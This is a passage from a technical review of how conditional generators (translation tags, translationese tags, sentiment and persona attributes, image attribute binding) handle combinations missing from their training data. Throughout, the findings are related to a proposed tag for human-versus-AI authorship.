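On the trained pairs, by contrast, the four arrangements differed by less than 0.3 BLEU on each data set.

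The tag for the input language is redundant, because the sentence already shows its language, yet adding the tag raised the off-target rate in every case. A plausible reason is that the tag makes the input language even easier for the network to use. The same could happen in a metadata header with many fields, if the network learns to predict the author from the other fields instead of reading the author field.

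The best tag position varies between collections. *Understanding and Mitigating the Uncertainty in Zero-Shot Translation* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2022) compared the first and third arrangements in the table on two other collections. The first arrangement produced less off-target output than the third on one collection (23% against 38%) and more on the other (32% against 21%).

They also found that 5.8% of the training examples in the second collection had a "translation" in the wrong language, mostly the language of the input. These are tag errors in the sense of the previous section, and they affected mainly the unseen pairs. Removing the bad examples cut the off-target rate on those pairs from 32% to 10% with one arrangement and from 21% to 7% with the other, while quality on the trained pairs hardly changed. Wang and colleagues got a similar improvement without retraining by blocking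 every word fragment that doesn't occur in the requested language. With both measures, the lower rate fell to 3%. Blocking can't be used the same way for authorship tags, because there is no list of words that only an AI author would use.

The position of the tag also affects the kind of mistake. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LCS*, examined models trained on English paired with about a hundred languages. When a tag for the requested language came before the input, 39% of outputs on unseen pairs were in the input language and 4% were in English. When a tag for the input language came before the input and one for the requested language came before the output, less than 1% were in the input language and 72% were in English. After they removed the mislabelled examples, the first model wrote in the right language 82% of the time and the second 29%.

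In the second model, the tag also lost influence as the sentence went on. Sun and colleagues measured the output in stretches of five words and found that the share in the right language fell by about 20% from the beginning of the sentences to the end, while the share in English rose by about as much. The first model stayed much steadier. Its decoder can draw on the tagged input at every step, whereas the second model's tag is only the first item in a growing output. An authorship tag at the start of a document is also the first item in a growing text when an ordinary language model processes it, and documents are far longer than sentences. Inserting metadata at random points throughout the text, as Hubinger and colleagues propose, might help.

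### Large language models in 2025 and 2026

Off-target output, meaning text in the wrong language, is still an open problem for dedicated translation models. *Registering Source Tokens to Target Language Spaces in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2025) describes reducing it as key to better translation between unseen pairs. Many people now translate with general-purpose language models instead, and request the target language in words.

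In *TransClean*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) tested 12 such models with downloadable weights on 22 language pairs, ten of them without English. When the prompt contained only the source text and the names of the two languages, much like a tag, between 0.7% and 32% of outputs were in the wrong language. The higher figures are probably inflated, because some models added long explanations in English, which the automatic language detector may have counted as wrong-language output. When the prompt asked for only the translation, 11 of the 12 models had rates between 0.4% and about 4%, and the twelfth had a rate of 14%. In the samples they inspected, the wrong language was mostly English or the input language, as in the older models.

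These rates are much lower than Chen and colleagues' 29%, though the tests differ. One likely reason is that language models learn to write each language from ordinary text before learning to follow translation requests, which resembles decoder pretraining on a very large scale. Another is that the models may have seen many of the pairs in training, since the researchers don't know what the training data contained.

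Pairs without English remain harder in other ways. In *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) found lower quality on these pairs across 15 models, including two dedicated translation networks and Google Translate. The comparison is imperfect because the test sentences for pairs with and without English came from different collections. Their main quality measure, COMET, can also miss output in the wrong language. According to *How Important is \`Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025), it can give a high score to a Russian translation when the user asked for Ukrainian.

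A smaller version of the failure occurs in the middle of otherwise correct output. In *Language Confusion Gate*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) had leading models of that year translate into Arabic, Hebrew, Korean and Thai. The share of responses with at least one stray Latin letter was 0.67% for GPT-5-Chat, 0.50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.35% for Claude Sonnet 4, against 5.07% for a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family. When a small Qwen model was at risk of switching languages, a word fragment in the right language was among its three most likely choices 99% of the time, but a fragment in the wrong one was the most likely choice 57% of the time. Part of the cause is that fragments from common languages tend to get higher scores regardless of context. The requested language therefore does influence the model's choices, but the bias toward familiar output is sometimes stronger.

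### Tags for original and translated text

Translated text tends to be simpler and more explicit than text originally written in the same language, and its word order and word choice often follow the source. Linguists call this translationese. In *Translationese as a Language in "Multilingual" NMT*, Riley, Caswell and colleagues (2019) treated original and translated French as two languages, each with its own tag. They then asked the model to translate original English sentences into "original" French, a combination it had not seen in training.

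Riley and colleagues had no record of which side came first in their 41 million English-French training pairs, so they trained a classifier to judge from the French text alone. Its examples of original French were French news articles, and its examples of translated French were machine translations of English news. On human translations, the classifier reached an F1 score of 0.81, where 1 would mean that it found every original text and flagged nothing else. It may have relied partly on subject matter, since French and American newspapers cover different politics. To rule this out, they trained another classifier on French articles machine-translated into English and back, which keeps the subject the same. Its F1 score was only 0.68.

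They tagged the training pairs with the first classifier, trained a translation model on them, and compared it with a model trained without tags. The test sentences were originally written in English. Native French speakers who also knew English rated each translation's adequacy (its quality given the source) on a six-point scale.

| Model | BLEU | Adequacy |
|---|---|---|
| No tags | 43.9 | 4.51 |
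| Tagged, asked for translated French | 44.6 | 4.67 |
| Tagged, asked for original French | 41.5 | 4.72 |

Requesting original French lowered the BLEU score, but that does not necessarily mean the translations were worse. The reference translations for English originals are themselves translationese, so an output loses points for sounding less like a translation. The raters also compared outputs side by side for fluency, without seeing the source. They preferred the "original" output in 31.9% of comparisons and the untagged model's output in 26.6%, and rated the two equally good in the rest. In one example, the untagged model translated "tax free" word for word as "libre d'impôt", while the tagged one wrote the more idiomatic "pas imposable".

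Not all of this improvement comes from the unseen combination. The tagged model was also significantly more adequate than the untagged one when asked for translated French, a combination it had seen in training, and the difference in adequacy between its two tags was not significant. Tagging seems to have helped the model in general, perhaps because it no longer had to average over two kinds of French. The best evidence that the unseen combination had an effect is the fluency comparison between the two tags. Raters preferred "original" French by 30.7% to 24.2%, though agreement between them was low, at 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

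In a separate test on both English and French originals, giving each half its matching tag raised BLEU from 42.0 to 42.5. The same method lowered BLEU from 34.0 to 33.6 for English to German, even though the German classifier was more accurate than the French one (an F1 score of 0.85). Riley and colleagues suggest that 5 million training pairs were too few to split in two. Asking for original German from English originals lowered BLEU by 8 points, a much bigger drop than in French. Only the French output had human ratings, so it is unclear how much of the German drop comes from more natural German and how much from worse translation.

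The experiment also shows that a model learns what a tag means from the examples that carry it. Riley and colleagues tried replacing the classifier with a simple rule based on sentence length, reasoning that a translation stays close to the length of its source. On sentences first written in French, requesting original French with the resulting tag lowered the BLEU score from 44.5 to 36.2, when it should have raised it. They suspect that the rule had selected for some unrelated feature of the data.

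Tagged back-translation, an earlier method by some of the same researchers, tags every back-translated pair in the training data so that the model can tell these pairs from human translations. The tag was meant to show that a machine had produced the input, but in effect it also marks the output as original, because the output side of every such pair is text that somebody originally wrote in that language. When Riley and colleagues used the tag in requests, scores rose on test sentences whose references were original French and fell on the others. These requests were also unseen combinations, because no human-written input had carried the tag in training. Adding the classifier's tags to this method gained another 0.2 BLEU in French and nothing in German.

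Language models in 2026 still tend to write translationese in languages other than English. *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) found more of it in Spanish and German than in Greek and Pashto, although Spanish and German have far more training data. One of its suggested explanations is that more of the Spanish and German data is translated text.

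### How close this comes to an authorship tag

Riley and colleagues' experiment is the closer of the two to an authorship tag. Its tag describes how a text came about, and a reader can notice the difference only in style. The missing pairing also has no examples by definition, just as there are no examples of superhuman work by human authors.

In both experiments, the input could also override the tag, because original English always comes with translated French in training, and Spanish always comes with English. The results may differ because Spanish is easy to tell from English, while original and translated English look much alike. If a network could tell them apart 80% of the time, and each made up half of the data, the input would supply only 0.28 of a possible 1 bit of information about the style of the French. The tag settles whether the French has the features that the classifier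 looks for. If so, an authorship tag should control the output most reliably where human and AI texts are hard to tell apart, and least reliably where the content makes the author obvious, as superhuman quality would.

The cell was probably not quite empty either. A classifier with an F1 score of 0.81 will have labelled some translations as original French, presumably the ones that read most naturally. The model would then have seen original English inputs paired with natural French under the "original" tag, the combination the researchers later requested. These errors would have helped, because the mislabelled translations were good examples of the desired output. Mislabelled examples among superhuman documents with a human tag would not help in this way, because they are AI texts.

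The analogy is limited because the translation model had plenty of original French in its training data and only had to write it in response to a different kind of input. A superhuman text by a human would have to combine two properties in the same document, and no example of that exists. Even in translation, the "original" tag didn't change everything. Human translators tend to keep their sentences close in length to the source, and the model still did this when given the tag. Riley and colleagues point out that every training pair contains a translation, so the model never saw the freer relation between two texts that would both read as originals. It could learn word choice from original French alone, but sentence length relative to the source is a property of the pair.

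## Text generators asked for new combinations of sentiment, topic and persona

Researchers have also tested text generators on new combinations of attributes that are easier to judge than authorship, such as emotion, sentiment, topic and tense. They train a model on texts tagged with some combinations, withhold others, and use classifiers to check whether the texts generated for the withheld combinations show each requested attribute.

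### Pairs of emotion and act

Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Seen to Unseen*, used everyday conversations in which each reply is labeled with an emotion and an act, such as informing or asking a question. They trained on 18 of the 24 possible pairs of six emotions and four acts, and tested on the other 6. The table gives the percentage of replies with the requested emotion or act for the CTRL method, which places control codes before the text, for their own method, DCG, and for DialoGPT, the dialogue model that DCG builds on.

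| Method | Emotion, trained pairs | Emotion, new pairs | Act, trained pairs | Act, new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL | 71.27 | 67.34 | 43.15 | 33.50 |
| DCG | 71.07 | 70.66 | 39.09 | 38.98 |
| DCG without its extra loss | | 60.41 | | 38.07 |
| DialoGPT, no tags | | 50.36 | | 27.82 |

CTRL's accuracy fell 4 points on emotion and almost 10 on act. On new pairs, its act accuracy was less than 6 points above that of a model given no tags.

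DCG keeps the language model fixed and trains a small network that turns the names of the requested attributes into vectors, which go before the conversation. The same network handles every value, so what it learns about "surprise" from one pair can carry over to another. Training also adds a disentanglement loss to the usual one:

L = −log [ P(r | d, c) / ( P(r | d, c) + Σ P(r | d, c′) ) ]

Here r is the real reply, d is the conversation so far and c is the correct pair of tags. The sum runs over made-up pairs c′ in which at least one value is wrong. The loss is small when the correct tags make the reply much more likely than the wrong ones do. It penalizes a model that ignores the emotion tag, because such a model would give the reply the same probability whatever the emotion tag is.

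The usual loss does not train the model on combinations that never occur in the data. The disentanglement loss can, because its made-up pairs can include withheld combinations, but it teaches the model only which texts do not fit them. Applied to authorship tags, it would make an AI's superhuman text less likely under "human, superhuman" than under "AI, superhuman". That would weaken the learned association between AI authorship and superhuman quality without showing the model what a human's superhuman text looks like.

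In the experiment, the loss made a difference of 10 points on emotion but only 1 on act. DCG's tiny gap on act is also partly due to its lower score on the trained pairs, where it was 4 points below CTRL. Small differences here call for caution because the classifier's results correlated with human judgments at only 0.52 for emotion and 0.39 for act.

Zeng and colleagues also examined CatPrompt, which learns separate vectors for each attribute and joins them on request. Its 24 joined prompts nearly collapsed into four points, one per act, so the model hardly distinguished the emotions. The researchers attribute this to the act coming last in the prompt.

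### Three ways to withhold combinations

The benchmark by Zhong and colleagues, called CompMCTG, covers ten methods and four collections of reviews, with between 8 and 40 combinations of attributes in each. It splits the combinations in three ways:

- Hold-Out withholds a single combination and trains on all the rest. The test is repeated for every combination.
- ACD, short for attribute compound divergence, trains on half of the combinations and tests on the other half. It picks the halves so that pairs of values that are common in one are rare in the other.
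- Few-Shot trains on as few combinations as possible while still including every value. In the collection with 40 combinations, that leaves 5 for training.

The loss of accuracy on new combinations depends heavily on how the halves are chosen. With random halves of one restaurant collection, CTRL and DCG lost almost none of their accuracy. With halves chosen by ACD, CTRL lost about 6% of its accuracy and DCG about 2%. The table shows percent accuracy on trained combinations and then on new ones, averaged across all attributes and collections.

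| Method | Hold-Out | ACD | Few-Shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL | 78.9 → 75.1 | 77.8 → 70.0 | 77.9 → 65.9 |
| DCG | 79.7 → 76.7 | 78.4 → 67.7 | 78.9 → 59.3 |
| Contrastive Prefix | 83.8 → 80.4 | 81.2 → 69.8 | 79.9 → 57.6 |
| Dis-Lens | 84.8 → 55.6 | 85.5 → 49.5 | 87.8 → 51.5 |
| FUDGE | 59.4 → 42.1 | 57.2 → 41.5 | 58.0 → 40.9 |
| Llama 2 with examples in the prompt | 62.6 → 40.8 | 63.0 → 42.1 | 62.8 → 43.0 |
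| ChatGPT with examples in the prompt | 56.6 → 49.2 | 57.1 → 49.8 | 56.6 → 49.5 |

Choosing every attribute at random would score about 41%, so FUDGE and Llama 2 had almost no control over new combinations. The test was harsh for the two chat-era language models because their prompts used codes such as "cuisine-0" instead of words, and they had to work out the meaning from five examples. For a trained combination, all five examples showed that combination, but for a new one they were a random mixture, so the drop reflects less helpful examples as well as the new combination.

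FUDGE uses a classifier to raise the probability of words that lead towards the requested attributes. In this benchmark, the classifier had one output for each combination, so the output for a withheld combination had no positive training examples. Using a separate classifier for each attribute avoids this problem. *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) combined a classifier for political text with one for nontoxic text by multiplying their probabilities. Like the recombination formula, this assumes that the attributes are independent given the text. The generated text was about as nontoxic as with the nontoxicity classifier alone and about as political as with the political classifier alone. This was an easy case, since polite political writing is common and the language model was probably trained on plenty of it.

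Dis-Lens had the best accuracy on combinations seen in training, but its accuracy fell the most on new ones. It represents each attribute as a region in an abstract space and generates text from where the requested regions overlap. Zhong and colleagues plotted these regions for a model trained on four combinations of sentiment and topic. They found overlaps for those four but almost none for the four missing ones, because training had pulled the regions together only where real texts had both attributes.

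### Which attribute gives way

An average over attributes can hide a complete loss of control over one of them. Two results from the Few-Shot split show this:

| Method and collection | Attribute | Trained combinations | New combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL, Yelp reviews | Sentiment | 90.1 | 81.9 |
| | Tense | 89.7 | 62.7 |
| | Person (singular or plural) | 76.6 | 47.5 |
| DCG, mixed reviews | Topic | 95.2 | 83.8 |
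| | Sentiment | 71.6 | 40.3 |

CTRL's average on the Yelp reviews fell from 85% to 64%. The model still controlled sentiment fairly well, but its choice of singular or plural was no better than chance. Its training data contained only two combinations, with opposite values for all three attributes, so each tag predicted the other two perfectly and no example could show which tag governed which feature. The model may still have gotten sentiment right because it had already learned what "positive" and "negative" mean.

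The mixed reviews cover films, hotels, tablets and cars. In this split, each topic appeared with only one sentiment in training, so every new combination paired a topic with the opposite sentiment. A model that picked the sentiment at random would be right half the time. DCG was right 40% of the time, so about 60% of its texts had the topic's sentiment from training instead of the one in the tag.

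When Zhong and colleagues withheld just one combination of the mixed reviews, DCG's accuracy on sentiment fell from 73.9% to 56.6%, while its accuracy on topic fell only from 95.4% to 94.3%. On a collection of Amazon reviews with 25 times as many training texts, the same method lost almost no accuracy on either attribute. More data may have helped, though the collections differ in other ways too.

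Which attribute drops more also depends on the method. When CTRL replaced DCG on the mixed reviews, again in the Few-Shot split, topic fell more (85.5% to 74.2%) than sentiment (68.7% to 61.2%). A developer can't predict from the attributes alone whether control over "human" or "superhuman" would weaken more.

### Practising recombination during training

Zhong and colleagues suspect that models place a new combination too close to a familiar one. A request for a positive sports text in the present tense then produces one in the past tense, because all the positive sports texts in training were in the past tense. Their remedy, Meta-MCTG, makes the model practise on combinations that it does have. At each step, it takes a batch of examples A and a batch B whose combinations rearrange the attribute values in A. The model then minimizes

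L(θ; A) + λ · L(θ − α∇L(θ; A); B)

where θ stands for the trainable numbers, L for the method's ordinary loss, α for the size of a training step and λ for the weight of the practice, usually 0.01. The second term measures how well the model would handle batch B after learning from batch A alone. Training thus favours changes that help with rearranged combinations as well as the ones in front of it.

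Accuracy on new combinations improved in 17 of 18 comparisons, by at most 3.64 points. The method needs trained combinations that are rearrangements of each other, so it can't be used in the Few-Shot split. It could be used with the authorship table, where "human, ordinary" and "AI, superhuman" rearrange into "AI, ordinary", which has examples. But the model could practice only on that rearrangement, and "AI, ordinary" text is much easier to write than "human, superhuman" text.

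### Requests in plain English

Zhang, Glass and He (2022), in *PCFG-based Natural Language Interface Improves Generalization for Controlled Text Generation*, replaced tags with English commands, such as a polite request for a sports news report. They generated the commands with a probabilistic context-free grammar (PCFG), a set of rules for building sentences through random choices, to give the model many wordings of each request.

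Their models controlled length along with either the topic of a news report or the sentiment of a Yelp review. To create new combinations, the researchers removed the length from all training commands for one topic or sentiment, then asked for that topic or sentiment at a particular length. A small GPT-2 model that simply continued the command got both attributes right only slightly less often than after training on complete commands. Its accuracy fell from 61.2% to 59.3% on news and from 54.7% to 53.7% on reviews. The accuracy of a version of FUDGE with the same commands fell from 91.4% to 54.8% on news and from 64.0% to 4.6% on reviews, where a random choice among the 25 combinations would be right 4% of the time.

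The good result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the training data still included sports reports of every length and lacked only the mention of their length. The model could therefore learn what a short sports report looks like, whereas existing documents contain no superhuman work by humans to learn from. Zhang and colleagues also didn't run a model with ordinary tags in this test, so the English wording may not be the reason for the good result.

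In a separate experiment, they removed all the texts on one topic from the training data and then requested that topic by name. The GPT-2 model wrote on the missing topic 22% of the time, compared with 97% for topics it had trained on. When the missing topic was world news, the request still had some effect, because some outputs were sports reports, a kind of text the model had trained on, that named several countries.

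### Personas that go against type

Persona requests test a similar conflict in models trained to follow instructions. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, Liu, Diab and Fried (2024) described a person by a demographic group and a stance, and asked models for statements that this person would agree with. They call a persona incongruous if people in the group are less likely than others to hold the stance, based on Pew Research Center surveys. A political liberal who wants a much larger military is an example.

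They tested seven models on 60 stances, 20 each on politics, race and gender, and collected 50 statements for every persona. GPT-4 classified each statement as supporting the requested stance or its opposite. Its labels closely matched those of human raters (F1 score of 96.3%). The table gives the average percentage of statements that supported the requested stance.

| Subject | No group given | Group that fits the stance | Group that clashes with it |
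|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 91.6 | 92.5 | 75.9 |
| Race | 89.3 | 89.1 | 81.2 |
| Gender | 83.8 | 82.8 | 78.1 |

On average, the models were 9.7 points less steerable towards incongruous personas. The prompt stated the stance outright, so a model only had to express it in its own words. Naming a group that fits the stance made almost no difference, but naming one that clashes with it lowered steerability by 16 points in politics. Some of the statements then took the group's typical view. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models overgeneralize from the group, since most of its members do hold that view. The gap tended to be larger for stances on which the groups disagree more.

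These combinations are rare but do exist. The researchers left out stances that fewer than 5% of a group hold, and they note that 44.5% of Americans who call themselves liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most typical of the other side. The models' training data probably included texts by such people. A model can therefore produce a common combination instead of the requested one even when it has been trained on some examples of the latter.

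Better instruction-following reduced the problem unevenly. GPT-3.5 had no gap on gender, but in politics it dropped from 100% to 83.5%. In Tulu 2 models trained with direct preference optimization, which teaches a model to favour the preferred of two answers, the political gap was 24 points at 7 billion parameters and 9 at 70 billion. In Llama 2's chat models, it was about 15 points at both sizes. GPT-3.5 also followed instructions best overall, but its statements for a given persona were much more alike than other models' statements. An author tag might likewise work by producing one stock imitation of a human writer.

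### Persona tests from 2026

The newer tests mostly use small models with downloadable weights. In *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement*, Chu, Pong and colleagues (2026) gave Llama, Qwen and Mistral models of 7 to 8 billion parameters the backstories of survey respondents and had them predict each person's answers. With only a prompt, the models were right 27% to 29% of the time. After extra training that repeatedly tied the persona to the person's real answers, the models were right 38% to 41% of the time.

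The largest improvement was in politics, where Llama rose from 13.8% to 48.4% and Mistral from 13.8% to 47.2%. Qwen also started at 13.8%. Identical scores from three models suggest they were giving the same answers whatever the persona. If so, some of the improvement may come from switching to answers that are more common among respondents, rather than from following unusual personas. The scores also mix personas that fit the stereotype with ones that don't, so they can't be compared directly with the gap Liu and colleagues measured.

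*Output Composability of QLoRA PEFT Modules for Plug-and-Play Attribute-Controlled Text Generation* (2026) tested small add-on modules that control sentiment and topic at once. Training the modules clearly improved control in Llama models but sometimes reduced it in Mistral. The models built for joint control were also worse at controlling a single attribute than the best single-attribute models.

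A model may also decline the request. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) describes HER-32B, a model that sometimes refused to introduce itself as a person with an intellectual disability, citing rules against stereotyping. A commercial model asked to pass as a human author might have similar rules, unlike a predictor that has only learned to continue text.

How strongly a model responds to one attribute is a poor guide to how strongly it will respond to another. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, measured the effects of 57 persona attributes in seven pairs of open models, each pair being a model before and after further training. They changed one attribute at a time and recorded how far the odds between two answers moved. Fine-tuning OLMo-3 on example responses strengthened the effect in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task,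 but the effect of gender shrank in all three kinds of task. The pattern of strengths also depended on the wording of the prompt. In all six pairs tested with new wording, fresh measurements predicted the model's responses better than the old pattern did, even after rescaling.

A model can also respond strongly without responding accurately. When Zhou and colleagues compared models with human surveys, the more responsive model of a pair sometimes matched people's answers less well. Correcting that model's overall confidence removed most of the difference, but it still put some groups in the wrong order. Likewise, a large change in output when an authorship tag is changed would show that the tag has an effect, but not that the text has become more like a human's.

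## Image models and unfamiliar combinations of objects and attributes

A text-to-image model asked for "a red cube and a blue sphere" may swap the colours, colour both objects red, or leave one object out. Feng, He and colleagues (2022), in *Training-Free Structured Diffusion Guidance for Compositional Text-to-Image Synthesis*, documented all of these errors in Stable Diffusion, the leading open image model at the time. Attaching each attribute to the right object is called attribute binding.

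Binding errors can occur even when the request is for ordinary things, such as a red cube and a blue sphere. Failure on combinations missing from the training data is a different problem, although it can produce similar pictures. It is the closer parallel to "human author, superhuman quality".

### How a model loses track of its adjectives

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a picture remains. Two components connect the picture to the prompt, and binding can fail in either.

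The text encoder turns the prompt into one vector for each token. Each vector also takes in information from earlier words, so the vector for "cube" can carry "red". But the vector for "sphere", which comes later, can pick up "red" as well as "blue". Feng and colleagues showed this by encoding "a green bag and a red apple", keeping only the vectors for "a red apple", and generating an image from them. The apple had a solid green area. When they encoded "a red apple" alone and used the same starting noise, the apple looked normal.

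The other component, cross-attention, passes information from the words to the picture. Each patch of the picture divides a total weight of one among the words:

output = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

Q comes from the patches, K and V from the words, and d is the length of the vectors. The softmax turns the match between a patch and each word into a weight. A patch that gives most of its weight to "cube" mainly receives the contents of the vector for "cube". The words "red" and "cube" can get their weight from different patches. As Chefer, Alaluf and colleagues (2023) point out in *Attend-and-Excite*, an object may also get no patch at all. In one of their examples, the model drew a bowl and left out the blue cat.

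Feng and colleagues also blame misplaced attention for some errors. In a picture of a bear and a bird, the word "bird" got some attention around the bear's mouth, which ended up looking like a beak. But for colours, their evidence points more to the text encoder. After they cleaned up the word vectors for a yellow kitchen with black and white floor tiles, "yellow" still got a little attention on the tiles, but no yellow appeared there.

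Some examples fit more than one explanation. Stable Diffusion tended to draw yellow bananas when asked for "a yellow apple and red bananas". The word "yellow" may have influenced the vector for "bananas", or the model may have drawn yellow bananas because bananas are usually yellow.

### Early tests and repairs

Feng and colleagues tested 500 prompts that each named two coloured objects, and asked people to check the pictures. Only 34.5% of Stable Diffusion's pictures contained both objects, and 19.2% contained both in the right colours. Missing objects were therefore a more common failure than wrong colours. When both objects were present, the colours were right 56% of the time.

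The fix, which needs no retraining, splits the prompt into noun phrases and encodes each one separately, so that an earlier "red" can't affect the encoding of "blue sphere". The share of fully correct pictures rose to 22.7%, mostly because more pictures contained both objects (38.0%).

Chefer and colleagues worked on cross-attention instead. For each object word s, they find the patch that gives it the most weight and compute

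loss = max over s of (1 − highest weight on s)

During the first half of the drawing steps, Chefer and colleagues adjust the unfinished picture to reduce this loss, which strengthens the most neglected object. For prompts with two coloured objects, people preferred the resulting pictures 77% of the time, against 6% for plain Stable Diffusion and the rest for two other methods. Colours improved too, although the loss doesn't measure colour, because the vector for "cat" already carries information from the word "blue". The method was weaker on subjects that rarely occur together, such as an elephant with a sombrero. These pictures looked less realistic, which Chefer and colleagues attribute to the combination lying outside what the model had learned about real images.

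*T2I-CompBench++* (Huang, Duan and colleagues, 2023) is a larger test with 8,000 prompts, including 1,000 each for colour, shape and texture. A second model scores a picture of a green bench and a red car by answering the questions "a green bench?" and "a red car?" separately and multiplying its probabilities of "yes". For each kind of attribute, 200 test prompts use adjective-noun pairs from the benchmark's training prompts and 100 use new pairs. These are new only relative to the benchmark, so a model trained on billions of captioned pictures may have seen many of them.

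### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Current models handle most simple binding prompts correctly. *FiRe* (2026) reports that GenEval, a common test, has 550 prompts, including a category for binding colours to objects. *EPIC* (2026) treats GenEval as substantially saturated and finds that GenEval's automatic evaluator has become unreliable. The evaluator marked 227 pictures from one system as failures, but GPT-5.5 judged 190 of them correct.

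Crowded scenes are harder for image models. *Easier Painting Than Thinking* (2025) introduced a test called T2I-CoReBench because the prompts in earlier tests described scenes with too few elements. *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) lists published scores, out of 100, for T2I-CoReBench's multi-attribute prompts: 75.9 for OpenAI's GPT-Image-1, 77.9 for Google's Nano Banana and 79.6 for Alibaba's Qwen-Image. In the paper's own run, Qwen-Image scored 91.0, so the roughly 11-point difference apparently came from how the test was run. A modified Qwen-Image scored 95.5 in the same setup, and that score can be compared only with the 91.0.

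The newest models still struggle on tests designed to find their limits. *GenOlympiad* (2026) covers nine abilities, including text in pictures and instructions that contradict how the world works. Under strict scoring, Nano Banana Pro reached 23.9 and GPT-Image-2.5 reached 14.9. When the language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts, the unchanged GPT-Image-2.5 rose to 33.0, so part of the difficulty must lie in working out what the prompt asks for. *MultiBind* (2026) tests whether models mix up attributes between several subjects, and *CoBind* (2026) proposes another training-free repair for binding errors.

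Outsiders don't know what the training data contain, so they cannot tell from these scores how a model handles a combination absent from the data. Testing this requires experiments in which researchers choose every training picture.

### Combinations that the training data lack

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) begin *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* by observing that Stable Diffusion could draw lizards in many colours, but when they asked for a panda in a new colour, it changed the background or the lighting instead. They suspect that its training data contained no pandas in other colours.

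To study this in a controlled setting, they trained small diffusion models on pictures of a single shape, either a circle or a triangle, red or blue, and large or small. Each request was three binary digits, so there was no text encoder to confuse the attributes, and each picture had only one object, so attributes couldn't be swapped between objects. The training data covered four of the eight combinations: a large red circle and the three that differ from it in one attribute.

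The model eventually drew all the missing combinations correctly, learning those closest to the training data first. By the fourth pass through the data, it drew roughly the right shapes and sizes. Until about the tenth pass, it strongly favoured red, the colour of three of the four training combinations. Around the twentieth, it began to use blue correctly for combinations one change away from a trained one. It learned the small blue triangle, which was two changes away, around the fortieth.

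The last step looked sudden, and Okawa and colleagues explain this with a simple model. Suppose a combination needs n skills, the model learns each with probability p at every step, and it never forgets one. The probability that it has all of them after t steps is

P = (1 − (1 − p)ᵗ)ⁿ

If a model has a 50% chance of having each of three skills, its chance of having all three is 12.5%, which rises to 73% when the chance for each skill is 90%. Part of the suddenness also comes from the scoring, which multiplies the accuracies for shape, colour and size, whereas adding them gives a smoother curve.

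A developer who stops training once the familiar combinations look right may therefore stop too early. But in Gu and colleagues' translation experiments, longer training often made unseen pairs worse. A likely reason is that the model could fit the translation data with a rule that ignored the tag, whereas Okawa and colleagues' data showed each attribute changing by itself.

Results from a less favourable training set support this explanation. The set contained large red circles, large red triangles, large blue circles and small blue triangles, so the only small shapes were triangles. When Okawa and colleagues requested small circles, the model drew small triangles. They trained it further with large blue triangles added, but this did not help. Adding small circles made the model forget other things it had learned.

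The frequency of examples in the training data also affected learning. With about ten large blue circles in the data, the model quickly learned to change colours, but it needed more examples to learn to change shapes. In a test on photographs of celebrities, the order of learning held only partly, and the model was slower to learn to draw men, who were less common in the data.

### The conditional-independence diagnosis

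Gaudi and colleagues ran harsher experiments with coloured digits. Each digit appeared in only two of ten colours (the digit 9 in one), which left 81 of the 100 pairings unseen, and the model usually failed on those. In another version, each digit appeared in its two favoured colours half the time and in the other eight the rest of the time. The model then drew the requested pair 99.98% of the time, so making some pairings less frequent did no harm as long as they still occurred in training.

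The digits picked up their training colours because a single tag stands for an average over them:

p(x | digit) = Σ p(x | digit, colour) · p(colour | digit)

The sum runs over colours, and the last factor comes from the training data, so the trained model violates the independence that the recombination formula requires. On a measure that is zero under independence, the violation was 0.16 with all pairings equally common, 0.30 with favoured colours and 2.75 with most pairings missing.

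The training penalty in their method, CoInD, measures this violation directly:

loss = usual loss + λ · ‖s(x | a, b) − s(x | a) − s(x | b) + s(x)‖²

Here s is the score, the direction in which a small change to the picture x raises its log-probability fastest. The penalty is zero when the prediction for two tags equals the one the recombination formula builds from single tags. If the weight λ is too large, the model can bring the penalty to zero by ignoring the tags.

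| Unseen combinations, requested directly | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 33.1% | 68.8% |
| Three-dimensional shapes with six attributes | 95.9% | 99.6% |
| Smiling men, model trained from scratch | 2.5% | 8.6% |
| Smiling men, Stable Diffusion after extra training | 56.6% | 58.6% |

Accuracy varied widely around the averages. When Gaudi and colleagues generated digits with the formula, some unseen pairings were correct over 90% of the time and others almost never, even with the penalty. Many of the wrong pictures had colours from a nearby pairing in the training data.

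The penalty did not always help, either. With a model trained from scratch, it lowered the formula's accuracy on smiling men from 10.6% to 8.8%, while two separate models, one per attribute, reached 24.2%. The much better results from Stable Diffusion probably reflect its earlier training, which must have included many smiling men, even though the extra training left them out.

When Gaudi and colleagues increased the "smiling" attribute in portraits of men, the standard model added long hair, earrings and makeup along with the smile, because only women smiled in its training data. With the penalty, the smiles grew wider and the men still looked like men.

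### What carries over to authorship tags

A predictor that has seen superhuman quality only in AI texts could make the same mistake as the model that gave smiling men earrings. When asked for higher quality, it would then also add the style, structure or habits of an AI author. The yellow bananas and small triangles suggest a similar tendency to produce the familiar pairing. The panda suggests that the requested property could also appear in the wrong place. For example, a text might describe its human author as a genius without being any better than usual.

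Ordinary AI documents help the model separate the two tags. If the collection has ordinary human, ordinary AI and superhuman AI documents, each tag changes once while the other stays the same, as in the favourable experiment with shapes. Without the ordinary AI documents, "AI" and "superhuman" would always occur together, and the model could treat them as one attribute. A developer who filters out mediocre AI text to improve the data could therefore weaken the authorship tag.

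Three filled cells are not enough by themselves, however, because the experiment with smiling men had them too. Gaudi and colleagues' independence condition gives a formula for the fourth cell, which for the authorship table becomes

p(x | human, superhuman) ∝ p(x | human, ordinary) · p(x | AI, superhuman) / p(x | AI, ordinary)

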